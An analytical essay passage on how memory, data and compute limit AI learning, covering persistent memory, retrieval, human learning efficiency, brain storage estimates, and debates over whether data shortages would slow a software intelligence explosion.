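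The essay compares adding parameters to a network that learns only from rewards to enlarging a cave fed by only a trickle of water. The comparison seems right for storage, but larger models can still help in reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model reached a higher performance ceiling, presumably because it started with more knowledge and could compute more with each token.

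Ord expects the low yield to narrow what models learn. Pretraining improved models at thousands of things no developer had in mind, while reinforcement learning may make them very good only at the tasks they practise. If so, a general system would have to get most of its breadth from text written by people or other models.

### Starting again every session

A model with ample storage can still fail to remember yesterday's work, because its parameters stop changing after training. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, a forum post, compares such a model to a person with severe amnesia who keeps all their old knowledge and skills. That person could follow written instructions, but wouldn't learn to notice the recurring errors and odd cases that an ordinary employee soon spots, even in data entry. A supervisor could try to write everything down, but the post describes doing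 so as maddening.

The post also argues that memory can save compute. If a model needs 100,000 tokens of reasoning to work out how a company's accounts fit together, and forgets the answer, it has to generate those tokens again the next day. A 500-token note would save more than 99 per cent of them.

Long tasks alone don't seem to require lasting memory. METR, which tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Ord cites about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, and by May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. According to the forum post, METR's tasks may happen to need little memory. Models also start each task afresh, so the tests don't measure whether a system would be better at a job after six months than on its first day.

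In *Position*, Park (2026) compares the training of language models to the way people learn habits and motor skills, which takes many repetitions. People can also remember an event after experiencing it once, which depends on a part of the brain called the hippocampus, and Park argues that planning and symbolic reasoning require this faster kind of learning as well. The 1,000 exposures in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support the comparison with slow learning. The conclusion about reasoning is harder to accept now that language models do well in mathematics competitions. Park also gives little weight to the model's context, which lets it use a fact after reading it once, though only until the session ends.

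### Longer contexts and stored notes

The simplest remedy is to keep everything in the context. Patel's example of a month on the job comes to 100 million tokens, which would take up 200 gigabytes even with the smallest KV cache considered earlier. Developers instead have the model replace old parts of the context with summaries. In Yang's example, this fails when a user asks about something from the twentieth exchange and the model no longer has it.

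Retrieval keeps the full text outside the model and copies relevant passages into the context when needed. The same 100 million tokens take up about 400 megabytes as plain text, one five-hundredth the size of the cache. Finding the right passage is difficult because the most similar note isn't always the most useful one. In early 2026, Zhang and colleagues described MemRL, which leaves the model unchanged but records how well each stored experience worked when the model used it. They reported that it beat ordinary retrieval and a model without memory on all four of their benchmarks.

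### Lookup tables inside the model

DeepSeek described another design, Engram, in January 2026. It adds a very large table to the model, and the last few tokens of the text determine which rows the model reads. Finding a row takes the same small amount of work however large the table is. DeepSeek compared models with the same total parameters and compute per token, and reported better results when some of the parameters were in the table instead of in experts.

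A model using Engram can compute in advance which rows of the table it will need, so the table doesn't have to occupy scarce accelerator memory. DeepSeek reported that keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in ordinary server memory slowed the model by less than 3 per cent. Engram therefore adds storage capacity with little loss of speed. But training fills the table, which then stays fixed like the other parameters, so the model can't use it to remember later events.

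### Changing the parameters

Training a model further on its own experience would store that experience in its weights. In Yang's experiment with specialised books, further training improved only slightly on retrieval alone. A model that could consult the books scored 62.6 per cent if it had also trained on synthetic text about them, and 60.4 per cent if it had not.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Yun Luo and colleagues studied models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found that the larger ones forgot more when trained on new tasks, possibly because they had more to forget. It is unclear whether this holds for the largest models. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* claims, however, that one method of limiting changes to the parameters has nearly eliminated forgetting.

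Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised training. However, reinforcement learning is poor at storing new facts. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in a task's training data. Supervised training stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none of either, because the model hardly ever guessed a secret and so received no reward for it. There are 100 million eight-digit numbers, so relying on chance guesses is impractical.

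A system that has to remember a customer's account number therefore needs notes or supervised training. On three-digit addition, supervised training also stored about three times as much information about individual examples as reinforcement learning at the same accuracy. This gap is much smaller than Ord's thousandfold difference, probably because the answers were short.

A commenter on the forum post notes that if each user had separate parameters, a provider could no longer send a request to any idle machine, because only some machines would hold that user's version. Small adapters would help. Thinking Machines Lab's 3-million-parameter adapter takes up 6 megabytes in 16-bit numbers, so adapters for a million users would fit in 6 terabytes. If each parameter stored 2 bits of information, each adapter could hold about 750 kilobytes about its user.

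### Is the shortage one of bytes or of method?

These sizes suggest that most systems have enough bytes for what they need to remember. It is much harder to decide what to keep.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on useful biographies mixed with seven times as much text about people who appeared too rarely to be worth learning. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models had stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the extra text. The researchers then put the same marker at the start of every useful text, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia. Without being told what the marker meant, models of the same size stored half as much useful knowledge as they did without the extra text, which was ten times as much as they had stored without the marker.

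More training also helped. After 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3 even without a marker. A developer can therefore make up for poor selection with compute, but only for facts that come up often enough. This doesn't work for something a customer mentions once, unless the system recognises it as important and writes its own training material about it.

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to forgetting itself. It proposes judging a system by its average reward over a very long period, given a fixed compute budget. By this measure, forgetting something that never comes up again does no harm.

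A program that predicts electricity prices illustrates the current state of the art. Each month, its developers train a new network from scratch on the past twelve months of data. They discard everything the old network had learned, including lessons from earlier years that might still be useful. A better system would keep the useful lessons and drop the rest, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which lessons will be useful.

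### Are memory and compute separate limits?

Kumar and colleagues also argue that a limit on compute is a limit on information, because it restricts how much a system can take into account in each decision. A large memory is of little use if the system lacks the compute to search it.

Searching a large memory can take fairly little compute. Suppose a system has a billion notes and represents each one with 1,000 numbers. Comparing a question with all of them takes about 2 trillion operations, as many as a dense trillion-parameter model needs to write one token. An index can avoid most of the comparisons, at some risk of missing the right note. If the search returns 100 notes of 1,000 tokens each, the model needs 100,000 times as much arithmetic to read them as the full search took. Compute therefore limits how much of its memory a system can use at once far more than it limits how much the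 system can keep.

Memory can save compute in turn, as with the note about the company's accounts. Compute can also replace memory, as when a chip discards intermediate results and calculates them again. Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved in 2025 that in principle this second exchange can go surprisingly far. Any computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, can run in a working space of about

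√(t log t)

The best earlier bound, from the 1970s, was t / log t. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound for a trillion steps is about 6 million cells of working space, compared with 25 billion for the old one.

The proof divides the computation into blocks of roughly √t steps. A machine can change only about √t cells during one block, and what it does depends on the results of a few earlier blocks. Instead of storing all these results, the simulation recalculates each one when needed. The partly finished recalculations would ordinarily take up too much space, so Williams used a method by James Cook and Ian Mertz that writes new results over space already in use and later restores what was there.

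The saving has no direct practical use for AI. The amount of recalculation can grow exponentially with √t, so a computation of a trillion steps would never finish. The theorem also counts only working space and assumes that the machine can reread its input at any time. A model's parameters are part of the input when it runs, so the theorem gives no way to fit a trillion of them into a few megabytes. It also applies to Turing machines, which can't jump straight to any address in memory as real computers can.

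The assumption about rereading matters most for a system that learns from its own data. In Ran Raz's theorem, described earlier, the learner sees each example only once, and with too little memory it can need exponentially more examples. Self-made data is closer to Williams's case, because a model with the same parameters, prompt and random seed can write the same rollout again. A laboratory can therefore delete the rollout and use compute to regenerate it later. It can't regenerate data that comes from outside the system, such as a year of customers' reactions, so the system has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need.

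## Do people show that little outside data is enough?

In Tom Davidson's example, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but has already had some sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving, and has a brain shaped by evolution. How strongly the human example supports claim (c), that general systems will need little new data from outside, depends on how much of this earlier practice and evolution counts as training data. In this section, "memory" means storage capacity in both brains and models. Later in the section, it also means the accelerator memory and bandwidth that a computer would need to match a brain.

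### Counting a person's data

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the first report on a contest in which researchers train language models on that little text. One hundred million words is about 27,000 words a day for ten years, or roughly 133 million tokens in total. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, over 110,000 times as many.

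Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, estimates an adult's total at about 3 billion words by age thirty, including reading and inner monologue. That is nearly five words per waking second, faster than most people talk. A person who kept hearing 27,000 words a day would have heard only about 300 million by then, so much of Cannell's total must be the person's own thinking, which is endogenous data.

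Counting what reaches the senses gives a very different answer. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has received about 115 terabytes through the optic nerves, compared with 90 terabytes for 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each. He assumes roughly 16,000 waking hours, or 58 million seconds, and two million nerve fibres that each carry about one byte a second. Cannell assumes 10 million bits a second, which gives a similar total of about 10¹⁵ bits in the first three years and 10¹⁶ by the age of thirty.

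These totals depend on where one measures. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* (Cook, 2026) describes a calculation by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister that starts at the cones, the eye's light-sensitive cells. Each of the 6 million cones in one eye produces about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion bits a second in all. That is 200 times LeCun's rate for one eye, because the retina discards or compresses most of the signal before it enters the optic nerve. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives about 8 million bits a second for a high-quality YouTube stream, so LeCun's estimate equals one such stream per eye.

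Much of that video would be repetitive. A child who looks at a bedroom wall for an hour receives several gigabytes and learns almost nothing from them. Cannell accepts that vision is much more redundant than text, which he describes as a compressed summary of what people have seen. Learning depends on how much structure a child can extract from the stream, which nobody has measured.

### People who cannot see or hear

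If visual data explained why children need so few words, blind children should need many more. The physiologist Manfred Zimmermann estimated that vision delivers about 10 million bits a second, touch 1 million and hearing 100,000. By those figures, a child born blind receives about a tenth as much sensory data as sighted children.

Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed several blind children in the 1980s and found that, apart from some early delays, their language developed much like that of sighted children. One girl had a sensible meaning for "look". When asked to look up, she raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads. Marina Bedny and colleagues later found that adults born blind judged the meanings of words such as "sparkle" and "glimmer" much as sighted adults did.

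This is good evidence that people don't need the 115 terabytes of vision to learn language efficiently. It doesn't show that words alone are enough, because a blind child still has touch. At Zimmermann's rate, touch would supply about 7 terabytes in the first four years, over ten thousand times as much data as 100 million words of text.

People who can neither see nor hear would make a harder test. Cannell cites Helen Keller, who learned language through touch and later earned a university degree, as a rough limit on how much sight and hearing can contribute. However, Keller lost both senses at 19 months. By then, at 10 million bits a second, she had received about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, half of Cannell's total for early childhood. Deaf-blindness from birth is rare and often comes with other disabilities, which makes comparisons difficult.

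### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) contrasts the large amount of data people take in through their senses with how little of it appears in their behaviour. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries about one bit because the surrounding text makes it fairly predictable. The typist's output is therefore about 10 bits a second. Clark, in *Import AI 384*, lists similar rates for other skilled activities: 11.8 bits a second for competitive Rubik's cube solvers, 5 for one kind of memory contest and 18 for memorising a deck of cards.

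At 10 bits a second, a four-year-old's waking life comes to only 72 megabytes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that this measure counts only differences that change the outcome of a task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard, so 72 megabytes shouldn't be taken as the true size of the child's dataset. A child who watches a cup fall may learn something about falling objects without doing anything at the time. Zheng and Meister's result makes it doubtful that people use most of what reaches their eyes, but it doesn't establish how much they learn from it.

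### Models with a child's supply of words

The BabyLM contest tests how much a model can learn from words alone. Its main categories allow 100 million or 10 million words. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese. Since 2025, the rules have also limited how often a model may reread its text, to about ten times if it uses the full word allowance. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that people may learn more by remembering what they heard, but that dozens or hundreds of repetitions would be unrealistic.

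The best small models do very well at grammar. In one test, models must pick the correct sentence from a nearly identical pair, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". Some models trained on at most 100 million words scored about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) concluded from the first round that a human-sized dataset is enough to learn robust generalisations about language, though the models don't yet learn them in a humanlike way.

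Other abilities lag far behind. Charpentier and colleagues report that the models fall short of people on tests of language understanding. On a test of basic world knowledge, the models scored between about 48 and 56 per cent, where guessing gives 50. They also couldn't reliably pick up a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 20 to 40 times what a child gets. Another entry found the models well behind children at noticing when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation.

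Adding pictures hasn't helped so far. The strongest image-and-text model scored 55.8 on language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best text-only model. This is weak evidence against the sensory account, because captions made up half of the image model's text and the contest supplied ready-made image features that may have limited its performance.

In the text-only categories, scores were only weakly related to how much compute the developers used, so more compute alone evidently doesn't make up for the missing data at this scale. A child's supply of words seems to be enough for learning grammar, but children must get the rest of their knowledge either from other experience or by learning more from each word than current models can.

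### Evolution as earlier training

Evolution could have done some of the learning before birth. Whatever it learned had to pass through the genome, which has about 3.1 billion letters. Each letter carries at most 2 bits, so the genome holds no more than about 775 megabytes, and most of it seems to have little or no function. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome is far too small to set the strength of each one separately.

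Evolution can still pass on some specific knowledge. Cook cites laboratory mice that run for cover when they see images of predators, although neither they nor their recent ancestors had met one. But this kind of inheritance can't explain how people learn algebra or programming, which no ancestor practised until very recently. Evolution must have supplied something more general for those, such as a learning rule or a useful initial layout for the brain.

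The size of the genome limits how much information evolution could pass on, but not how much trial and error it needed to find that information, because even a short program can take an enormous search to find. Evolution also searched inefficiently. The only sign of a small improvement was a slight change in the number of surviving offspring, which was often hidden by chance. An engineer who measures the same improvement directly can learn about it much faster.

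If evolution mainly gave people a compact learning rule, developers would have to discover it only once, and their systems could then learn new subjects from little data. This would support claim (c). If evolution mainly gave people many adaptations to the world they live in, developers might need a great deal of outside data to reproduce them. The genome's size favours the first possibility, but its 775 megabytes could still hold many such adaptations.

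### A better way of learning

The brain may also learn efficiently because it is so large. If we treat its 100 trillion synapses as parameters, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At five tokens a second, a person would need more than 12 million years to take in that many. On this view, a person is like a very large model whose training stops extremely early.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, mentions this explanation in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) but doubts that it is the main one. He thinks that the brain's learning method differs too much from a language model's for the rule to apply, and that the explanation fits poorly with how people's skills level off with practice.

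Experiments by Kim and colleagues give another reason for doubt. The researchers project that even unlimited parameters would reduce the text needed only about fivefold, while language models learn from over 100,000 times as many words as children do. With present training methods, greater size alone would leave most of that gap unexplained.

People also seem to need surprisingly little computation to learn. Byrnes points out that raising a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. For AI models, he cites an estimate that training could take several hundred million times as much compute as running the finished model. He has no good explanation for the difference, but attributes it mostly to different algorithms.

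Cannell gives some of the credit to teaching. People learn from a curriculum that earlier generations refined over thousands of years, starting with everyday experience and moving on to carefully chosen text. Many BabyLM teams have trained models on easier material first, and this was again the most popular approach in the third round, but the best results came from new architectures and training objectives, including a diffusion model. That doesn't rule out Cannell's explanation, because sorting a fixed collection of text is a crude imitation of a teacher who notices what a pupil has misunderstood.

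### Replay, imagination and thought

People may also get more from their experience by producing training data from it. The clearest evidence comes from rats. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in the hippocampus that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept. In 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested whether this replay helps learning. During the rest period after each training session, they used electrical pulses to interrupt the bursts of activity in which replay occurs. These rats learned where the food was in a maze more slowly than rats that received the same pulses at other moments.

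Replay can go beyond what the animal has experienced. In 2010, Anoopum Gupta and colleagues recorded sequences of activity that corresponded to routes their rats had never run. In 2019, Yunzhe Liu and colleagues found something similar in volunteers who saw pictures in a scrambled order and knew a rule for rearranging them. During rest, the volunteers' brain activity followed the rearranged order more than the order they had seen. Such replay resembles training on synthetic data more than training repeatedly on the same text.

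Mental practice also improves people's physical skills, though usually by less than real practice. A pianist who imagines playing a passage gets no new information about the piano, but may learn to use existing knowledge more fluently.

It is much less certain that replay explains most of people's efficiency. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampus was damaged early in life. They had great difficulty remembering daily events, yet attended ordinary schools and reached a low-average to average level in language, reading and factual knowledge. Other parts of the brain may have replayed their experiences, but normal hippocampal replay can't be essential for learning facts.

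Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that repetition can stretch text at most 16-fold. If replay stretches people's experience far beyond that, the brain must be recombining the experience in more useful ways or using a better method to learn from each repetition.

The third BabyLM round included a small artificial counterpart. In the winning entry of a new category, a small model completed stories, a larger model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the small model learned from the scores. It averaged 37.6 overall on the round's evaluation, while the best model that simply trained on natural text averaged 43.5. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that such interaction doesn't yet work as well as ordinary pretraining.

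Groups of people can produce data that no member started with. Deaf children who came together in Nicaraguan schools from the late 1970s had no shared sign language, and their teachers didn't sign. They developed one among themselves, and younger children made it more systematic. Although the group created most of the language itself, most of it was outside data for each new pupil.

### How much does a brain store?

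Estimates of the brain's memory range from a few gigabytes to more than a hundred terabytes. The large ones are based on the number of synapses. A synapse's strength can store about 5 bits, so 100 trillion synapses could hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits. Cook gives Zheng and Meister's result as about 50 terabytes, although 5 × 10¹⁴ bits is closer to 60. Cannell assumes twice as many synapses. Ege Erdil estimates about 100 terabytes, which works out to one byte per synapse.

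Byrnes instead estimates how much a person has learned. He assumes that about 10 per cent of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, mainly stores the kind of information a language model holds, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Based on a comparison with language models from 2022, he thinks this information would compress to about 10 billion bits. Scaling up to the whole cortex gives 100 billion bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, he calculates that a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would reach about the same total, though he thinks that rate may be too high.

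| Estimate | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Cannell | 200 trillion synapses at 5 bits each | 125 terabytes |
| Erdil | Storage in the synapses | About 100 terabytes |
| Zheng and Meister, as given by Cook | 100 trillion synapses at 5 bits each | About 50 terabytes |
| Byrnes, corrected in 2024 | Learned information | At most about 100 gigabytes |
| Byrnes, original estimate | Learned information | At most about 10 gigabytes |
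| Zheng and Meister, as given by Cook | 100 years of input at 10 bits a second | Under 4 gigabytes |

The first three estimates are of how much the brain can store, and the others are of how much it does store. They can all be roughly right if the brain uses about 1,000 synapses for each bit of useful information. Byrnes suggests several reasons why it might. Each small area of the visual cortex has to learn separately to detect edges, whereas an artificial network can use one set of parameters across the whole image. Synapses also both store information and do the brain's calculations, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

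Byrnes made two corrections in 2024. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. With good compression, those books would take up about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, so Byrnes raised his limit tenfold. He also accepted that he had confused useful information with storage capacity, and that a learner may need much more capacity than its useful information takes up. It might keep track of a vast number of unlikely ideas about the world until evidence supports a few of them, then discard the rest. This may be why a large model that developers later shrink often does better than one that was small from the start.

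This second correction makes Byrnes's estimate harder to use as a guide to how much memory AI needs. A system might need 100 gigabytes to run with a person's knowledge, but many terabytes to learn as efficiently as a person.

### Matching a brain on chips

Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that a single GPU from 2021 could do arithmetic fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would take about 1,000 GPUs. Together they could run about 1,000 copies of it side by side, but they couldn't run one copy 1,000 times as fast, because each step would still have to read the whole network. A brain avoids this problem by storing each connection's strength where it is used.

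Newer chips have reduced the shortage but not ended it. Cannell's 125 terabytes would fill about 430 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Together, those chips could read the entire network 76 times a second, close to the 100 steps a second that Cannell takes as the brain's upper limit. By Byrnes's corrected estimate, a person's knowledge would fit on one Rubin chip, which could read all of it 220 times a second.

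Byrnes doubts that a system would need to read all its stored knowledge very often. People often fail to recall something until a friend gives them a hint, which suggests that most of what they know is unused at any moment. He originally gave a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 would be enough for human-level AI, once researchers had worked out the algorithm and spent a few years improving it. The PC's graphics card could hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge but not 100, yet Byrnes still stood by his estimate after the corrections.

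Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about whether memory can be compressed without requiring more computation. Byrnes understands Cannell to be objecting that the brain's bulky storage saves arithmetic, and that people are too capable to contain less linguistic information than a language model. Byrnes replies that people are better at working out how to do unfamiliar tasks, which doesn't require more stored facts. He also calculates that GPT-3 did about ten times as much "thinking" per operation as the corresponding part of the brain, whereas Cannell's objection implies that the brain should do more. This calculation treats one training step of GPT-3 as equivalent to a human thought lasting 0.3 seconds, which is little more than a guess.

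### Does compute set the level of intelligence?

Despite his emphasis on memory, Cannell proposed in 2022 that the capability of a well-designed brain or AI system depends mainly on the total compute used in its training. He calls this cumulative optimization power:

P = C × T

where C is the number of operations in each step and T is the number of steps. His estimates include 10¹⁷ operations for a honey bee, 2 × 10²² for a raven, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 10²⁵ for a person by about the age of thirty. Ranking systems by these totals gives roughly the order of intelligence one would expect. He predicted that AI would reach human level between 2026 and 2032, and put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 75 per cent.

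The human figure is very uncertain. Cannell starts with about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, but counts them as equivalent to 10¹⁶ GPU operations because a brain activates only a few of its connections at a time. Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ GPU operations a second a generous upper limit. That would make the human total 10²³, which GPT-3 exceeded in 2020. The ranking is also weak evidence, since Cannell chose the examples himself, and larger brains tend to have more compute, more memory and longer childhoods all at once.

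His model takes memory and data into account by assuming that storage capacity grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. His own table includes the computers that once maintained the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which learned nothing despite performing about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, thousands of times a person's total.

By Cannell's estimate, the largest AI systems now have far more compute than a person but still less memory. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 90 times the human total. A model with 10 trillion 8-bit parameters, the size Nesov expected developers to want in 2026, would have only 8 per cent of the memory capacity Cannell estimates for the brain. Cannell expected that systems well above the human compute total would probably no longer be short of compute. If such systems still learn less from a week on the job than a person does, the reason could be memory, data or the learning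 algorithm, and his model gives no way to determine which.

His explanation of why people outdid other animals depends heavily on outside data. An animal learns from its own life, while people also learn from others' experience through language. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10¹⁰ bits of carefully selected text and speech, drawn from a written record of about 10¹² bits, which summarises the experience of everyone who has ever lived. For example, a student can learn calculus from one book because other people spent centuries working out its contents.

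## What can be learned only from contact with the world?

Nobody has written the equivalent of a calculus textbook for much of what a general system would have to do, and the strongest case that outside data is the limit starts from that fact. In this section, "memory" mostly means persistent memory, which matters because a system can't regenerate outside data that it failed to keep.

### The Goodhart Singularity

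Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce systems that outdo people at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If AI systems improved themselves in isolation, Reed expects that their test scores would soar while their abilities outside the laboratory lagged behind. He reasons in five steps:

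1. Almost every skill takes practice.
2. Developers don't have the records from which a model could practise most things.
3. Better sample efficiency can't fix this, because in most cases the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data can't fix it either.
5. The data will therefore come only from using AI systems throughout the economy.

Reed's evidence for the first step is how uneven models' abilities are. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, where an engineer typically spends a week building one to fix a single observed failure. If reinforcement learning made models more capable in general, companies shouldn't have to work through failures one at a time. But skills do carry over between neighbouring fields. The coding model that Zhao and colleagues trained on programming puzzles it wrote itself gained 15 points in mathematics. Nobody seems to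 have shown a comparable gain in something as distant as negotiation, and Reed thinks companies would have advertised one by now.

For the second step, he asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that catching up would take tens of billions of hours of human labour, and thinks developers are in this position for most jobs. The web is full of advice about running a company but has hardly any step-by-step records of people doing it. Code is an exception because the text is the work. *Long-form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* makes a similar point about months-long projects. Companies' spending supports the premise. OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples, according to Forethought. Money can buy some of the missing records, though at that rate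 ten billion hours would cost $1.5 trillion.

The third step is true of a system that hasn't started the job, since even a very efficient learner can't learn without data. Once the system starts, it gets new data every hour, and it might need only a few weeks' worth, as a new employee does. Reed replies that developers couldn't design or recognise a learner this efficient without testing it on a wide range of real problems, which evolution had and a closed data centre would lack. Most of his dispute with Forethought is about this point.

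Reed gives two reasons for the fourth step. One is that a system can't tell whether it is improving at something it can't measure. He points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass automatic grading. This shows that the test is lenient, but gains on it could still be real. If half of the passing solutions are good regardless of the model's ability, a rise in the pass rate from 40 to 80 per cent doubles the share of all solutions that are good, from 20 to 40 per cent. The problem becomes serious if the share of passing solutions that are good falls as models train against the test, and we can't tell whether it does from a single figure.

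Reed's other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People often find out what they want only when they see what is on offer and what it costs, so before a product reaches the market there is no record of their preferences for a simulator to copy. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game. He plans strategies weeks ahead, but they are useless within minutes because the other players do things he hadn't thought of. It is hard to see how more computing power would get around this. But the argument applies to fewer tasks than "most things", since protein folding doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, and many customers want roughly what they wanted last year.

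Reed accepts that AI companies are their own customers for code, which weakens his argument as it applies to AI research. He also accepts that a company could get data by recreating parts of the economy, for instance by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras, but he expects that to be slow and expensive.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought agrees that trained models generalise poorly, and that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Its main argument is about a software intelligence explosion once that research is automated, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI systems while the supply of chips hardly grows. It considers four ways a shortage of data might stop this process or keep its results from spreading.

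The amount of training data can't keep growing exponentially. Forethought answers that forecasts of an explosion extrapolate software progress, which means getting the same ability from less compute *and* less data. But it concedes that much of this measured progress may have come from better data. Dwarkesh Podcast takes the same view in *The data black hole at the center of AI* and doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years.

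Data quality will also be harder to improve once AI systems surpass people. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on what experts already know. Beyond that point, a system would have to create better examples itself, by thinking longer or by setting tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find.

Forethought calls the next obstacle a paradigm tax. Models understand today's AI designs because people have written millions of posts and billions of lines of code about them. When an AI system invents a new design, no such material exists, and a few papers won't be enough for a learner that needs many examples. The system can write the material itself, but this takes compute.

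Forethought expects these last two problems to slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same factor. In its example, a bottleneck stretches the first step from four months to six and the second from one month to six weeks. It would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long. This is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it depends on the factor staying constant. If the delay grew from 1.5-fold at the first step to sixfold at the second, both steps would take six months and progress would not accelerate. That could happen if results become harder to check the further they are from anything people understand.

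A shortage of compute might stop the explosion even if a shortage of data doesn't. Forethought acknowledges that some software improvements may work only in larger training runs, which could very plausibly block an explosion, but it counts this as a shortage of compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that compute bottlenecks cut the returns to AI research to about a third, below the level at which progress would accelerate. It also proposes experiments to measure how much of past software progress came from data.

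The fourth obstacle is that today's models would need millions of examples of every job. Forethought expects AI systems to remove this obstacle before the end of the explosion, by inventing the highly sample-efficient algorithm described earlier.

### Can a system find a better way to learn without leaving the data centre?

This central step in Forethought's argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method produced strong players of both. Forethought suggests developing a method on some digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, and then testing it on very different ones, such as accounting software or the online game World of Warcraft. Developers would add a few real-world tasks and repeat the process until they found a method that transferred well.

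Forethought's best example of a way of learning that transfers is that of people, which evolved for life on the savanna but also works for string theory. But it evolved in the real world, so the example doesn't show that digital tasks would be enough. AlphaZero shows that a method can transfer without being efficient. It played tens of millions of games against itself to learn each board game, and it had the exact rules to practise with.

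Some researchers have tried to find learning methods automatically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the rule that turns experience into changes in a network. These researchers instead use a second network to determine what the first should learn from each experience. They train the second network so that the networks learning from it score higher, then freeze it and use it to train new networks on new games.

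In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) used toy environments to find a learning rule that also achieved what they call non-trivial performance on Atari video games. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* describes a larger effort, in which a rule discovered on 57 Atari games worked well on two other collections of games. The team then tested that rule and a second version, trained on 103 games, on more unfamiliar games. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes something closer to an AI system doing the research itself. A system based on language models wrote new learning algorithms for games with hidden information, and these outperformed the best existing ones.

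People designed all these games, but in *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried games defined by random neural networks. Each game has four possible moves and a state of 32 numbers. One random network determines the next state, and two others set the reward, half of it for following an arbitrary strategy and half for reaching certain states. Gaspard kept sixteen games on which an ordinary learner could beat simple patterns of moves, and trained a teacher on them for 225 million steps.

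On four generated games that Gaspard had held back, new pupils trained with the resulting rule got 96 per cent of the way from random play to the score of DQN, a standard hand-written algorithm. The rule did much less well on six games designed by people, which were a different kind from those it was learned on. On all six it beat the untrained teacher but lost to DQN, closing between 19 and 65 per cent of the gap between the two. On Space Invaders, three of its five pupils nearly matched DQN, while the other two did worse than pupils of the untrained teacher. This was one small run by an independent researcher, and more varied games or longer training might help.

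So there is decent evidence that learning rules can transfer between simulated games, but none of these experiments tested a rule on physical or commercial tasks or showed it learning from as few examples as a person needs. A reader of Forethought's article also suggested that good judgment in a fast-changing field may itself require efficient learning, in which case AI systems would need the algorithm before they could do the research to find it. Forethought expects the AI systems' numbers and speed to compensate for this weakness.

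One of its proposed routes would also require more memory. A system might learn a job by storing internal "thoughts" in its context instead of changing its parameters. Those thoughts would then occupy accelerator memory whenever the system worked, much like the KV cache of a very long text.

### Collecting the data for every job

Even the efficient algorithm would need some examples of each job. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months would supply over 300 years of experience. It guesses that AI systems could learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

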